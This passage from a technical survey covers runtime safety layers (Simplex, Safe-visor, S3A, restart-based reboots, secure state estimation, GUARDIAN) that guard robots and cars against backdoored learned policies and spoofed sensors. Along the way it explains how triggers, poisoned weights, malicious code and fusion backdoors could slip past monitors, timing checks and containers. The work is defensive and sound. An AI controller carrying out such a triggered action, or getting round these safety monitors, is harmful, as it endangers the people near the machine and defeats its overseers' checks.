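| Runs that stayed safe, Safe-visor | 99.02% | 99.958% |
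| Runs that stayed safe, Safety Advisor alone | 99.18% | 99.989% |
| Unverified commands accepted | 19.12% | 8.51% |

In the heating test, 0.98% of runs became unsafe, which used almost the entire budget. This is intended, because Safe-visor is designed to allow as many of the policy's commands as the budget permits. Each check took about 33 microseconds.

The budget applies to one period. If a triggered policy uses up 1% in each of a hundred periods, the chance of at least one violation could reach 63%, so engineers need to choose ρ for the machine's service life, not for a single mission. The calculation also assumes that the noise at each step is independent of everything else. A trigger that appears only in winter scenes breaks this assumption and makes the real probability higher than the calculated one.

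The first version also ignored the error from dividing the states into cells, so only simulation could confirm its guarantee for the real system. *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues, 2021) includes this error in the proof. It also extends the method from keeping the system inside a fixed set to enforcing rules about sequences of events, and it allows a simplified model with fewer variables, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In one example, a car follows another whose speed changes randomly. Safe-visor weights each possible change by its probability, whereas RSS would prepare for the hardest braking assumed to be reasonable, however rare.

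### Learned planners beside rule-based ones in cars

Carmakers and their suppliers now combine large learned planners with conventional software. Marco Pavone, who leads NVIDIA's research on autonomous vehicles, said at the launch of its Halos safety system that engineers can't use traditional compositional design and verification on driving systems developed end to end, according to NVIDIA. These systems use one network to turn sensor data into a driving plan, so engineers can't verify perception, prediction and planning separately.

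A diagram in NVIDIA's Halos product brief (2025) shows sensor data and navigation going both to an end-to-end model and to a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. It also has one block for safety guardrails and another for anomalies and uncertainty. Vehicle control then receives either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". This is close to Simplex, with the end-to-end model as the advanced controller, the modular stack as the likely source of the backup plan, and the guardrails as the decision module.

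The Mercedes-Benz CLA is a production car with this kind of design. According to NVIDIA, its DRIVE AV software uses an end-to-end stack for the core driving task and a parallel classical safety stack for redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA calls this a dual-stack architecture and says it makes the system predictable and verifiable as well as intelligent. NVIDIA has also released Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action model for driving with 10 billion parameters. In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, chief executive Jensen Huang lists the full system's parts as Alpamayo, a policy and safety evaluator, classical driving tools and the Halos operating system. The evaluator's name suggests that it chooses between the plans.

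The rules themselves are less clear. On its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* page, NVIDIA says it pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks" but doesn't specify them. An article on Self Driving Cars 360, apparently a copy of an NVIDIA post, describes a layer of deterministic, rule-based functions around the AI, including automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning and collision warning. Of these, only emergency braking acts on the vehicle. The warnings can help a human driver overrule a triggered policy, but they don't help in a robotaxi, which has no driver.

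Mobileye's published design gives the rules a more direct role. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' system, a learned function rates manoeuvres such as following or overtaking, and the planner considers at most 10,000 trajectories at a time. RSS defines which behaviour is safe, and the learned ratings are used for comfort and progress. *Vision Zero* (2019) calls RSS a "safety seal" on the car's decision-making, which implies that the rules have the final decision. It also proposes a variant in which the unverified controller is a person, as with the F-16, and RSS sets how the car brakes when the driver comes too close to another vehicle.

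RSS restricts the acceleration and leaves the rest of the manoeuvre to the planner, whereas the design in NVIDIA's diagram replaces the whole plan. This removes more of a triggered policy's influence, but the new plan has to start from the speed and position that the old one produced. The guardrails therefore have to reject a plan while the car is still in the fallback planner's recoverable region.

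The arbiter should choose either the learned planner's plan or the fallback's, not average them. If an obstacle is in the middle of the lane, the learned planner may pass it on the left and the fallback on the right, and averaging the two plans would steer the car into it. The arbiter must also be trustworthy. A neural-network evaluator could have its own backdoor, and if it was trained on the same poisoned data as the planner, the same trigger could make it approve the harmful plan. An anomaly-score check has the same limits as other backdoor detectors. Fixed rules such as the RSS distance avoid both problems, as long as the distances and speeds they use are correct.

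## Redundant sensors and the state the safety layer sees

Every safety layer described so far depends on a correct state estimate for its guarantee. Engineers protect the estimate with redundancy, measuring the same quantity in more than one way.

### What redundant sensors can and cannot protect

Redundant sensors can keep the safety layer's state estimate correct when some of them return false readings. Suppose the delivery robot is half a metre from the wall and moving at 1 m/s when a trigger appears and the policy commands full acceleration. The barrier filter should brake at full force. But if the attacker also spoofs the laser scanner, feeding it false signals so that it reports a distance of 2 metres, the filter permits full acceleration. Other distance sensors can expose the false reading. An attacker with a backdoor has a good reason to attack the sensors as well, because the spoofing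 needs to last only as long as the triggered action.

Redundant sensors cannot stop a policy that misbehaves on a true observation. If the backdoor's trigger is a real yellow sticker on a lamp post, additional cameras will show it too, so comparing them only confirms that the observation is correct.

Some triggers are false data, not real objects. In the network controllers of Uddin and colleagues, for example, the attacker alters the data stream. The trigger may never reach a policy that reads only a combined estimate if the software computing that estimate discards the false stream. This doesn't help a vision-language-action policy, which reads the camera images directly.

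| Attack | Does redundancy keep the trigger from the policy? | Does redundancy protect the safety layer? |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a lamp post | No | The layer's distances are correct anyway |
| False data from one of three distance sensors | Only if the policy reads the combined estimate | Yes |
| Sticker, plus false data from one of three distance sensors | No | Yes |

### Voting

The simplest way to combine redundant sensors is to have an odd number of them measure the same quantity and take the median. Suppose three sensors on the delivery robot report distances of 0.48, 0.51 and 2.00 metres to the wall, and the last reading is false. The median is 0.51 metres, so the barrier filter brakes at almost full force. If the filter used the average instead, about 1 metre, it would let the robot keep its speed.

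If two of the three readings are correct, the median lies between them or equals one of them. An attacker who sets the third reading to any value can therefore shift the median by no more than the difference between the two correct readings. In general, 2*q* + 1 sensors tolerate *q* false ones. With only 2*q* sensors, the *q* false readings can agree with each other and tie with the correct ones.

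With two distance sensors, the safety layer can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. It can use the shorter distance, which is safe as long as one sensor is correct, but then anyone who can make one sensor report a nearby wall can stop the robot. The same trade-off arises when the layer has to decide whether an obstacle exists.

| The layer treats an obstacle as real if | False sensors needed to hide a real obstacle | False sensors needed to create a phantom obstacle |
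|---|---|---|
| any of three sensors reports it | 3 | 1 |
| at least two report it | 2 | 2 |
| all three report it | 1 | 3 |

For a slow robot that can stop anywhere, the rule in the first row is the safest. On a motorway, a needless emergency stop is dangerous, so a majority rule may be better.

Voting only works if the sensors measure the same thing at the same time. A car travelling at 20 m/s covers 4 metres in 0.2 seconds, so two correct position sensors read 0.2 seconds apart will disagree by 4 metres. The software has to correct for the delay or tolerate the difference, and a false reading inside the tolerance passes unnoticed.

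### Comparing sensors that measure different things

Most machines don't carry three copies of every sensor, but they carry sensors that measure related quantities. For example, the position from a satellite receiver should change at the speed the wheel encoders measure. Secure state estimation uses a model of the dynamics to check such relations over several time steps and compute the state even when an attacker controls some of the sensors.

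Tan, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, use the standard linear model,

x(τ+1) = Ax(τ) + Bu(τ), y(τ) = Cx(τ) + e(τ),

where *x* is the state, *u* the command and *y* the list of readings from *p* sensors. The vector *e* is what the attacker adds to the readings. The attacker knows the state, the model and the defence, and can set *q* of the *p* sensors to any value. The one restriction is that the attacker cannot switch to different sensors along the way.

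A system is observable if the sensor readings over a period, together with the commands, determine the state. The delivery robot is observable from a position sensor alone because successive positions give the speed. It is not observable from a speed sensor alone, since a robot that starts 1 metre from the wall produces the same speed readings as one that starts 2 metres away.

If at most *q* of the *p* sensors are false, the readings determine the state uniquely if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2*q* sensors. Suppose two states both fit the readings, each with at most *q* sensors false. Then at least *p* − 2*q* sensors agree with both states. If the system is observable from those sensors alone, they can fit only one state, so the two must be the same. Conversely, suppose the system is not observable without some group of 2*q* sensors. Then the remaining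 sensors fit both the true state and some false one. An attacker can make half of the group match the false state while the other half matches the true one, and the readings do not show which half is false.

Three position sensors meet this condition for one false sensor because removing any two leaves one. Median voting is therefore a special case. A robot with two position sensors and three speed sensors fails the condition despite having five sensors, because removing both position sensors makes its position unobservable. If an attacker shifts one position reading by a constant 2 metres from the start, the two position sensors disagree, and the speed sensors can't break the tie because a constant shift doesn't change the speed, though they would catch a sudden jump.

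### Commands that are safe for every plausible state

When there are too few sensors to identify the true state, the safety layer can still choose a command that is safe for every state the readings allow. Tan and colleagues call these the plausible states. To find them, the software takes each group of p − q sensors, assumes they are all correct, and solves for the state. A state that fits all their readings is plausible. At least one group contains only correct sensors, so the true state is always among the plausible ones.

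The safety filter then solves the usual quadratic program with one set of barrier conditions for each plausible state. For a barrier function h(x) = Hx + c and a constant γ between 0 and 1, the conditions require

h(Ax + Bu) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

for every plausible *x*. This is linear in the command, and since the true state is on the list, the condition holds for it too. No step depends on identifying the false sensors.

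Tan and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane. Its eight sensors measure four values, the position and speed along the x and y axes, with two sensors for each value. Each value must stay between −4 and 4. The attacker controls one sensor each for x position, x speed and y position. All four values start at 1. The attacker's readings describe an imaginary vehicle that starts at 2 in the three affected values and follows the same dynamics under the same commands, so the readings are always consistent with the model.

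The software tries all 56 groups of five sensors and finds four plausible starting states. The x position and x speed are either both 1 or both 2, and the y position is either 1 or 2. A position of 1 with a speed of 2 is not plausible because the position readings don't change at a rate of 2. The y speed is certain because both of its sensors are correct. The filter kept the real and imaginary vehicles inside the limits and changed the nominal command only when necessary.

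The attack still restricts where the real vehicle can go. Both vehicles receive the same command, so the filter cannot bring them closer together. Speeds in this model decay at a rate of 0.2 per second, so an initial speed difference of 1 eventually adds 5 to the distance between the vehicles along the x axis. That distance grows from 1 towards 6, and the permitted range is only 8 wide, so the real vehicle is eventually confined to a strip about 2 wide. If the imaginary vehicle had started with a speed of 3, the distance would have passed 8 after about six seconds, and no command could have kept both vehicles within the range. Tan and colleagues therefore guarantee safety provided that the quadratic program always has a solution.

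Engineers can also ask what they can guarantee before the machine starts, when they have no readings. With one false sensor on this vehicle, the attacker can shift the apparent position along either axis by any amount, so the example Tan and colleagues give of a set that is safe against every such attack limits only the two speeds. They argue that a robot can usually start in a region known to be safe, stand still while it collects readings, and then use the less conservative online method.

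The number of sensor groups grows quickly. With 20 sensors, six of them false, the software has to check 38,760 groups in every cycle. Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) note in *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* that computing the state under attack is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in all cases. A faster method splits the motion into independent components and, for each one, takes a majority vote among the sensors that can measure it. This gives the correct state if every component has at least 2q + 1 sensors that can measure it. With fewer, the false sensors may outnumber the correct ones on some component, and the vote can return the attacker's value.

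Their own method calculates a conservative bound on the barrier condition directly from past readings and commands, without computing the state, and the filter enforces that bound. In their numerical comparisons, this was faster than reconstructing every plausible state. The filter restricts the policy more than necessary, so they also offer a less restrictive version that solves a small part of the reconstruction problem.

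*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) adapts the approach to drones. The linear theory assumes exact readings from the correct sensors, but the flight version allows bounded noise and handles the drone's nonlinear dynamics with a reduced-order model, which has fewer variables. One component computes the plausible states and passes them to a safety filter. The paper reports that the filter kept the system safe under sensor attacks, first in simulation with the flight software in the loop and then on a real drone. Hardware tests are useful because a simulated sensor has exactly the noise that the designers assumed.

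### Listing the possible attacks in advance

Designers can reduce the number of cases by listing which sets of sensors an attacker might falsify together. Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2024) call each set an attack pattern in *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems*. For each pattern, they use all the sensors outside it to run an extended Kalman filter, a standard estimator that combines a motion model with noisy readings. Whichever pattern the attacker uses, one estimator receives only correct readings. The command must satisfy a barrier condition for every estimate, with a margin for the estimator's error.

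False readings can push the estimates so far apart that no command satisfies all the conditions. The software therefore also runs an estimator for each pair of patterns, which ignores the sensors in both. Suppose the estimates for patterns 1 and 2 differ by more than a threshold. If either pattern is the real one, the estimator for the pair receives only correct readings. The software drops either estimate if it is more than half the threshold away from the pair's estimate. With 10 patterns, this takes 55 estimators, one for each pattern and one for each of the 45 pairs.

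The method works only if the state can be estimated from the sensors left after removing any two patterns, which is the 2q condition again. If conflicts remain, the software drops the estimate that fits its own sensors worst. This step is weaker, because a careful attacker can make false readings fit the model perfectly, as in the previous simulation with the imaginary vehicle.

Zhang and colleagues use a neural network as the barrier function and train it on sampled states by penalising violations of the barrier conditions. In one simulation, a mobile robot with two satellite positioning receivers and an inertial sensor for orientation must stay on a road and avoid a pedestrian while an attacker spoofs one of the receivers. Training took about 10 minutes on 32,768 samples. The robot avoided the pedestrian, while a neural barrier function trained without regard to attacks led to a collision.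 In the other simulation, a spacecraft must stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from a target satellite. Training took about 24 minutes, and again only the fault-tolerant version stayed within the limits.

The robot example depends heavily on the list of patterns. The two patterns affect the second reading of each coordinate, so the first is always correct. If either receiver could give false readings, removing both would leave only the orientation, and the method's assumption would fail. The probability guarantee also requires the spacing between training samples to approach zero. The spacecraft's network learned from 4,096 samples in six dimensions, or four values per dimension, so the evidence for the method there comes from the simulated flight, not the proof.

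Different kinds of sensors can also check each other using a map. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) considers a drone with navigation sensors and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in all directions. The software computes several position estimates, each from a different group of navigation sensors. For each estimate, it uses the map to calculate the scan that the lidar should return from that position, and discards the estimate if the actual scan doesn't match.

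The lidar readings may be false too. Zhang and colleagues assume that a spoofer can alter only a narrow sector of the scan, normally within 8 degrees. Their software divides the scan into sectors and leaves out one at a time until the rest fits the map. In a simulated city, a delivery drone using this method avoided the buildings, while one using a baseline controller crashed. The method needs an accurate map, and the 8-degree limit reflects what attack equipment could do at the time. The proof would not cover a spoofer with a wider beam.

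### Margins for a bounded error

Even sensors that work correctly have errors, and a safety layer has to allow for them. Suppose the delivery robot, with h = −2x1 − x2² and α(h) = 2h, is moving at 1 m/s and its estimated position is −1. If the estimate is exact, h is 1 and the barrier condition is u ≤ 0, so the filter allows constant speed. If the estimate may be wrong by 0.2 metres either way, the robot could be at −0.8, where h is 0.6 and the condition is u ≤ −0.4. The filter then has to brake at 0.4 m/s² or more, as if the wall were 20 centimetres closer.

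A speed error of 0.1 m/s tightens the limit further. In the worst case the robot is at −0.8 and moving at 1.1 m/s, so *h* is 0.39 and the limit is u ≤ −0.65.

A measurement-robust barrier function builds this correction into the condition. It evaluates the barrier condition at the estimated state and adds a term that covers the largest possible effect of the error:

dh/dt − (error term) ≥ −α(h).

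In the example with a position error alone, α(h) is −4x1 − 2x2², so it changes by 4 per metre, and an error of 0.2 metres needs a term of 0.8. At speed 1 the condition is −2(1 + u) − 0.8 ≥ −2, which again gives u ≤ −0.4. When the uncertain quantity multiplies the command, as the speed does in −2x2(1 + u), the error term also grows with the size of the command. Strong braking then increases the term it has to overcome, which is one reason these functions can be cautious.

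The correction is valid only if the error stays within its assumed bound, and a spoofed sensor's error has no bound. The filter therefore needs voting as well as an error margin. If each correct sensor is accurate to within 0.2 metres, the median of three is also accurate to within 0.2 metres, whatever a single spoofed sensor reports, and the filter can use u ≤ −0.4.

### Bounds on a learned estimator

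Many machines use a neural network to compute their position from a camera image. Small changes to the image can shift the network's output by a large amount, so a fixed error bound taken from ordinary tests is not safe against an attacker. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) calculates a new bound in every control cycle, assuming that the attacker can change each number in the observation by at most ε.

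The software first uses neural network verification to compute guaranteed upper and lower limits on the network's output for every image within ε of the one received. These images include the one the camera would have delivered without the attack. The software then widens the limits by the network's known error on unaltered images, which gives a box of possible states that contains the true one. Finally, it tests the policy's command against the worst state in the box.

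The test uses a safety value V(x), which engineers compute in advance with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. V is at least zero exactly when the controller can keep the machine safe under the worst disturbances. The command passes if it would keep V ≥ 0 for every state in the box. Otherwise the filter substitutes the command that gives the best result for the worst state.

Even this best command may leave some state in the box unsafe. Suppose the delivery robot is moving at 1 m/s with an estimated position of −0.8, accurate to within 0.1 metres. The robust barrier condition requires braking at 0.6 m/s². If the uncertainty suddenly grows to 0.4 metres, the robot might be at −0.4, and the condition requires 1.2 m/s². The robot can't brake that hard, so the quadratic program has no solution. The approach of Rober and colleagues applies full braking instead. If the robot was in the safe set, full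 braking keeps it there, because more braking is better at every position in the box. While the filter was working, the robot could not have reached the states that full braking cannot save.

This argument holds only if one direction of control helps every state in the box that is near the edge of the safe set. It would fail if a vehicle's position were so uncertain that it might be at the left or the right edge of the road, since steering away from one edge would take it over the other. Rober and colleagues state this condition as an assumption that the software must check during operation, and they prove the result for machines with a single command variable.

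Their main test uses a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 metres of the centreline. A network estimates its position and heading from an 8-by-16-pixel image of the runway. With ε = 0.021, an attack made the unfiltered aircraft leave the runway, while the filtered one stayed on it. Along one stretch of about 3 metres, the box of possible states extended past the runway's edge, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. Rober and colleagues also sampled 100,000 trajectories consistent with the altered observations, and none left the runway. Each cycle took about 0.032 seconds of the 0.1 available.

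They then compared the filter with three kinds of robust barrier function on a system whose single state variable must stay between −1 and 1. The system's sensor is much more sensitive to false data near the lower limit than near the upper one.

| Method | With ε = 0.1 | With ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement-robust barrier function | Safe, but more cautious than GUARDIAN | The optimisation fails |
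| Robust barrier function with one maximum error | Safe, but equally cautious at both limits | Guarantees only a set larger than the safe one |
| Robust barrier function with adaptive tuning | Violates the lower limit | Guarantees only a set larger than the safe one |
| GUARDIAN | Safe, cautious mainly near the lower limit | Safe |

This is a fair demonstration that fixed error bounds become impractical when the attacker can cause large errors, although Rober and colleagues chose the test system to bring out the difference. They also point out that the three barrier methods were not designed for attacks. For larger machines, the main obstacle is computing V, as is usual with Hamilton-Jacobi methods.

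The bound ε covers small changes spread over the image, and a sticker makes a large change to a few pixels, so it falls outside the guarantee. If the estimating network has its own backdoor, it may also return a wrong position when a real sticker is in view, even though the camera works and nobody has tampered with the image. Engineers base the margin they add on the network's normal error, measured on images without the trigger, so it would be far too small.

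### Common causes

Voting, secure state estimation and lists of attack patterns all depend on a limit to how many sensors can give false readings at once. Designers easily set this limit too low, because one cause can affect several sensors. Three satellite receivers on one roof pick up the same false radio signal. Two cameras of the same model, running the same software, may fail to detect the same obstacle.

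If three sensors are each wrong 1% of the time, independently, at least two are wrong together about 0.03% of the time. If a shared cause also makes all three wrong 0.1% of the time, that rises to about 0.13%, more than four times as much. The 0.03% figure is irrelevant if an attacker can trigger the shared cause at will.

Sensors can also share a blind spot because of where they are. In another simulation, Rober and colleagues gave a vehicle its distances to four landmarks. When the landmarks formed a square, false readings caused only moderate errors in its estimated position. When most of them lay along one diagonal, the same attack caused larger errors even though the vehicle still had all four distances, because they carried redundant information along the diagonal and little across it. GUARDIAN's computed boxes grew in the affected regions, so the filter became more cautious there and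 kept all twenty trajectories safe. A standard filter did not keep all of them safe.

The security of combined sensors has received little study. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on self-driving cars' perception systems. Only seven examine sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one description of the scene, and only four of those investigate coordinated attacks on several sensors. Sixteen studies propose fusion as a defence, often without testing it against the attack they demonstrated. Khan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the difficulty of synchronising several attacks, which needs expensive equipment and access to commercial systems. They conclude that researchers have wrongly assumed that redundancy provides security. They also report that simulated, coordinated false camera and lidar data can produce a confident detection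 of an object that doesn't exist, but they didn't test attack equipment.

The difficulty of synchronising attacks gives some protection. Seven studies are too few to show how much, and they provide little evidence about an attacker who needs to mislead the sensors only for the second or two that a triggered action takes.

The type of fusion determines whether a safety layer can vote across sensors. In early fusion, one network receives the raw or lightly processed data from all sensors and produces one list of objects. The network can combine weak evidence from several sensors, but the safety layer gets no separate estimates to vote on. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detection software, and a final step compares the results. An attacker can still mislead each sensor separately, as Khan and colleagues note, but has to succeed against several of them.

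A learned fusion model is also a common cause of failure for every sensor connected to it. Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *BadFusion* that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model that fuses camera and lidar data by tampering with the camera data alone. A correct lidar then gives no protection, because both sensors feed into the same wrong output. The safety layer should therefore receive at least one distance measurement that no learned model has processed, such as the nearest lidar return in the machine's path. Cofer's position monitors for the taxiing aircraft meet this requirement.

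Engineers can allow for common causes by listing attack patterns by cause instead of by device. Suppose a delivery robot has three satellite receivers, wheel encoders, and a lidar that locates it on a map. If only one device fails at a time, the robot can tolerate the false readings, since removing any two devices leaves at least two sources of position. But a single false radio signal affects all three receivers, so they form one pattern and the lidar forms another. Removing both patterns leaves only the wheel encoders, which measure speed but not position. A fourth satellite receiver would not help, but a camera that recognises surveyed landmarks would add an independent source of position. The computer that compares the readings is also a common cause, and extra sensors don't help if the policy's software can alter its result.

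## Keeping the safety layer independent of the compromised controller

Correct sensor readings are of little use if an attacker can interfere with the software that processes them. What the attacker can interfere with depends on whether the backdoor is in the policy's weights (the numbers that training produces) or in malicious code on the controller's computer.

### Poisoned weights and malicious code

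A weights file is a list of numbers. Other software loads it, combines the numbers with sensor data and writes the resulting command or short plan to a fixed place in memory. Poisoned weights can therefore produce bad commands, but they can't stop another program, change a stored speed limit or open a connection to the motors.

Malicious code can send commands straight to the motor drivers, overwrite the distance reading that the safety layer is about to use, or take up so much computing time that the decision module misses its deadline. The Stuxnet worm attacked industrial motors in this way, as Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) recount in *S3A*. The motors normally ran at 807 to 1,210 Hz, but in one instance the worm drove a motor at 1,410 Hz and then at 2 Hz while the operators received data that looked normal.

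A defender can't always tell whether an attacker has only poisoned the weights or has also added malicious code. Some model file formats can run code when loaded. The if-statement backdoor that Guo and Huang built was program code, and an attacker who can add an if-statement to the software can add other instructions too. A defender who receives only the weights and runs them with their own software can plan for poisoned weights, but one who installs a supplier's complete software package has to plan for malicious code.

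Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, give two conditions for a safety layer to have the same upper bound on the probability of a violation for every policy. The policy must have no access to the actuators except through the layer, and the set of commands the layer permits must not depend on content the policy supplies. The bound then holds even if someone replaces the policy during operation with a hostile one that knows the machine's exact state and every measurement error so far.

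Malicious code can break the condition on channels. Poisoned weights can't, but they can influence which commands the safety layer permits if that layer uses information from the policy.

### Moving the safety layer to its own hardware

Early Simplex designs ran the main controller (the policy's equivalent), the backup controller and the decision module as programs on one computer, so their safety also depended on the operating system. Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The System-Level Simplex Architecture*, moved the backup controller and the decision module to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. They applied the design to a cardiac pacemaker and to an inverted pendulum, a rod that a moving cart must keep upright. The pendulum stayed under control when they injected faults into the software controller and the operating system.

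The Secure System Simplex Architecture (S3A) of Mohan and colleagues uses the same division against deliberate attacks. In their pendulum test bed, the main controller ran on a Linux desktop computer and issued 50 commands a second. The sensors and motor were connected to the FPGA. The computer could read sensor values from the FPGA's memory and write a proposed command there, but it had no direct connection to the motor. Malware with full administrator rights on the computer could therefore only propose bad commands, as a controller with poisoned weights does, and the decision module on the FPGA checks those commands.

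S3A also monitors how long the controller's program takes to run. Control programs are usually simple and repetitive, so their running time hardly varies, and extra code makes them slower. The computer sends the FPGA a short message whenever the control task starts or ends, and further messages while it is idle. Without the idle messages, malware could run undetected between cycles of the control task. A small state machine on the FPGA compares the time between messages with the permitted minimum and maximum, and switches to the backup controller if either limit is broken.

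| Measurement on the pendulum | Time |
|---|---|
| Normal running time of the control task | 4.8 to 5.4 µs |
| Running time that the FPGA accepts | 4.6 to 5.7 µs |
| Longest delay before a timing alarm | 5.7 µs |
| Delay when the decision module monitors only the pendulum | 100 ms |

Mohan and colleagues tested the decision module by sending the motor the voltage that would topple the pendulum fastest, and the module reacted after five control cycles. (Their table gives 10 ms, but five cycles at 50 Hz take 100 ms.) The timing check is more than 10,000 times as fast as the decision module. The test malware was only a loop of arithmetic added to the control program, and even its shortest version triggered the alarm. However, the researchers had switched off interrupts and one processor core to keep the timing steady. Malware could also learn to send the timing messages on schedule, since they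 come from the computer under attack. The check on the pendulum's physical state would still apply in that case.

The timing check is much less useful for a backdoored policy. Many neural networks perform the same multiplications whatever the input, so a trigger barely changes their running time. If the backdoor is an if-statement that was already in the software when engineers measured its normal timing, the measured range already includes the time it takes. Malicious code can also use more time unnoticed in a large policy. Park and colleagues measured 243 ms for the policy π0.5 to produce one sequence of actions. If that time varied by just 1%, malicious code could use 2.4 ms unnoticed, about 450 times the pendulum controller's entire running time.

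Separate hardware adds cost and weight, so some designers run both controllers on one computer and isolate them in software. Chen, Feng and colleagues did this on a small Raspberry Pi drone in *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018). The untrusted controller ran in a container, a closed-off environment that shares the host's operating system, and could use only one of the four processor cores. It received sensor data over an internal network and had no direct access to sensors or motors.

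These restrictions were not enough. When Chen and colleagues ran a program in the container that constantly read or wrote a large array, the drone drifted and crashed. The cores share one connection to memory, and the program left too little bandwidth for the safety software. After they limited how much memory traffic each core could generate, the same attack made the drone wobble but not crash. In another test, they flooded the internal network with messages, and the drone flew in widening circles until the monitor detected the growing attitude error, cut the connection and switched to the safety controller.

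This design handles attacks that starve the safety software of resources. It stops protecting the system if the attacker breaks out of the container, which Chen and colleagues assume cannot happen. They recommend a verified operating system for the host but used ordinary Linux because no available autopilot hardware worked with a verified one.

### Restarting the computer in time

Another approach lets malware take over the whole computer, but only briefly. Malicious code can change a program in microseconds, but the machine it controls has inertia and needs time to move from a safe state to an unsafe one. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses that time to restart the computer and reload its software from read-only storage.

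After each restart, the network and debugging connections stay off while a safety controller keeps the machine stable and another program calculates how long the machine could tolerate an attacker with full control. The computer sends the restart time to a separate timer, which accepts only one setting per restart. Then the connections open and the normal controller starts. When the time is up, the timer sends a signal to the processor's reset pin, and no software on the computer can prevent this.

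A restart time is acceptable if no sequence of commands can make the machine unsafe before the reboot finishes, and if the safety controller can then return the machine to the recoverable region without passing through an unsafe state. If no restart time is acceptable, the connections stay off and the safety controller moves the machine further from danger.

Suppose the delivery robot stands still 2 metres from the wall. Malware that accelerates it at 1 m/s² for *t* seconds moves it t²/2 metres, and the robot needs another t²/2 metres to stop, so it can accelerate for at most √2, or about 1.41, seconds and still stop in time. The reboot counts towards this limit because the motors keep following the last command until it finishes. If the computer takes 0.39 seconds to reboot, the timer must restart it within about 1.0 second. If the robot is already moving towards the wall at 1 m/s, the limit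 falls to 0.58 seconds, which leaves 0.19 seconds of normal operation. If the computer took 10 seconds to reboot, the robot would need more than 100 metres of free space, unless something else limited its speed.

Abdi and colleagues calculated restart times for a two-fan laboratory model helicopter that had to avoid hitting the surface below and for a simulated warehouse that had to stay between 20 and 30 °C.

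| | Model helicopter | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time before a restart | 1.23 s | 6,235 s (about 1 h 44 min) |
| Reboot time | 0.39 s, measured | 10 s, assumed |
| Share of time the normal controller runs | 64.3% | 99.9% |

They then attacked the real helicopter in three ways. They stopped the control task, fed it false sensor readings, and switched off the fans as soon as normal operation began. The helicopter never hit the surface, but under the last attack it spent most of its time rebooting or recovering and made no progress on its path. In the warehouse test, it was 45 °C outside and the attacker turned on both heaters. The computer restarted before the room reached 30 °C, and the safety controller then cooled the room.

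The method assumes that the stored software contains nothing malicious, so if a backdoor was there from the start, each restart would reload it. The machine could still stay safe, because the timing calculation allows for any command from the normal controller, including triggered ones. This requires that the safety controller, the timing calculation and the startup code are clean, and that no part of the policy runs before the timer is set. Restarting at fixed intervals, which Abdi and colleagues suggest for machines too fast for the full method, offers little protection against a backdoor, because it works by interrupting attackers who need time to break in. A backdoored policy can respond to its trigger as soon as it starts.

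Redundant computers have a similar weakness. In *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint*, Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues (2022) point out that many fault-tolerant designs assume the controllers never all fail in the same way at once, but an attacker can exploit a weakness they share. One design they describe, BFT++, runs copies of the controller with different memory layouts, so that an intrusion crashes at least one copy and starts a repair. This takes at most four control cycles. Different memory layouts wouldn't expose poisoned weights, because every copy would compute the same action when the backdoor is triggered.

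### How poisoned weights can still affect the safety layer

A safety layer that runs on its own hardware can still fail if an attacker has compromised the source of its inputs. Suppose the policy and the safety layer both get their obstacle list from the same neural network, and a trigger makes that network omit a pedestrian. The policy then drives on, the safety layer permits it, and the safety guarantee fails.

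Wan and colleagues prove that better checking can't make up for data that doesn't distinguish safe situations from unsafe ones. If two situations need different decisions but produce the same data, the probability of permitting an unsafe command in one and the probability of not permitting a useful command in the other add up to at least 1. A layer that lets the car continue 99% of the time when the road is empty will also let it continue at least 99% of the time when the network has hidden a pedestrian. The layer needs data from another source to tell the two situations apart.

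Perception Simplex, which Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Synergistic Simplex*, gives the safety layer its own obstacle detector. The detector uses conventional geometry on laser-scanner data, and its designers proved that it finds any obstacle at distance *x* whose height is at least kx + b, where *k* and *b* depend on the scanner and the software's settings. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.1, it is guaranteed to find an obstacle 20 metres away if the obstacle is at least half a metre tall. A car that has to stop for half-metre obstacles must therefore be able to stop within 20 metres. If it brakes at 6 m/s², its speed can't exceed about 15 m/s, or less once its reaction time is included. Within these limits, the guarantee holds whatever the camera network reports. However, the detector can't identify obstacles, and the only response is a full stop.

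To avoid needless stops, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer also use the learned system's lane detection, although safety standards normally forbid this. They represent the software as a graph in which arrows show how faults can spread, and treat two functions as independent if no path of arrows connects them. Lane detection and obstacle detection are independent by this definition, even though both use the same sensors.

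This is a reasonable model of accidental faults. But an attacker who poisoned the training data of both networks could make one trigger hide the obstacle and shift the lane boundary, so that the obstacle appears outside the car's path. The graph would show no connection unless engineers had included the training data in it. The guarantee doesn't hold for a backdoored lane detector, so the safety layer should take lane positions from a map or do without them.

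#### A filter guided by the policy's attention

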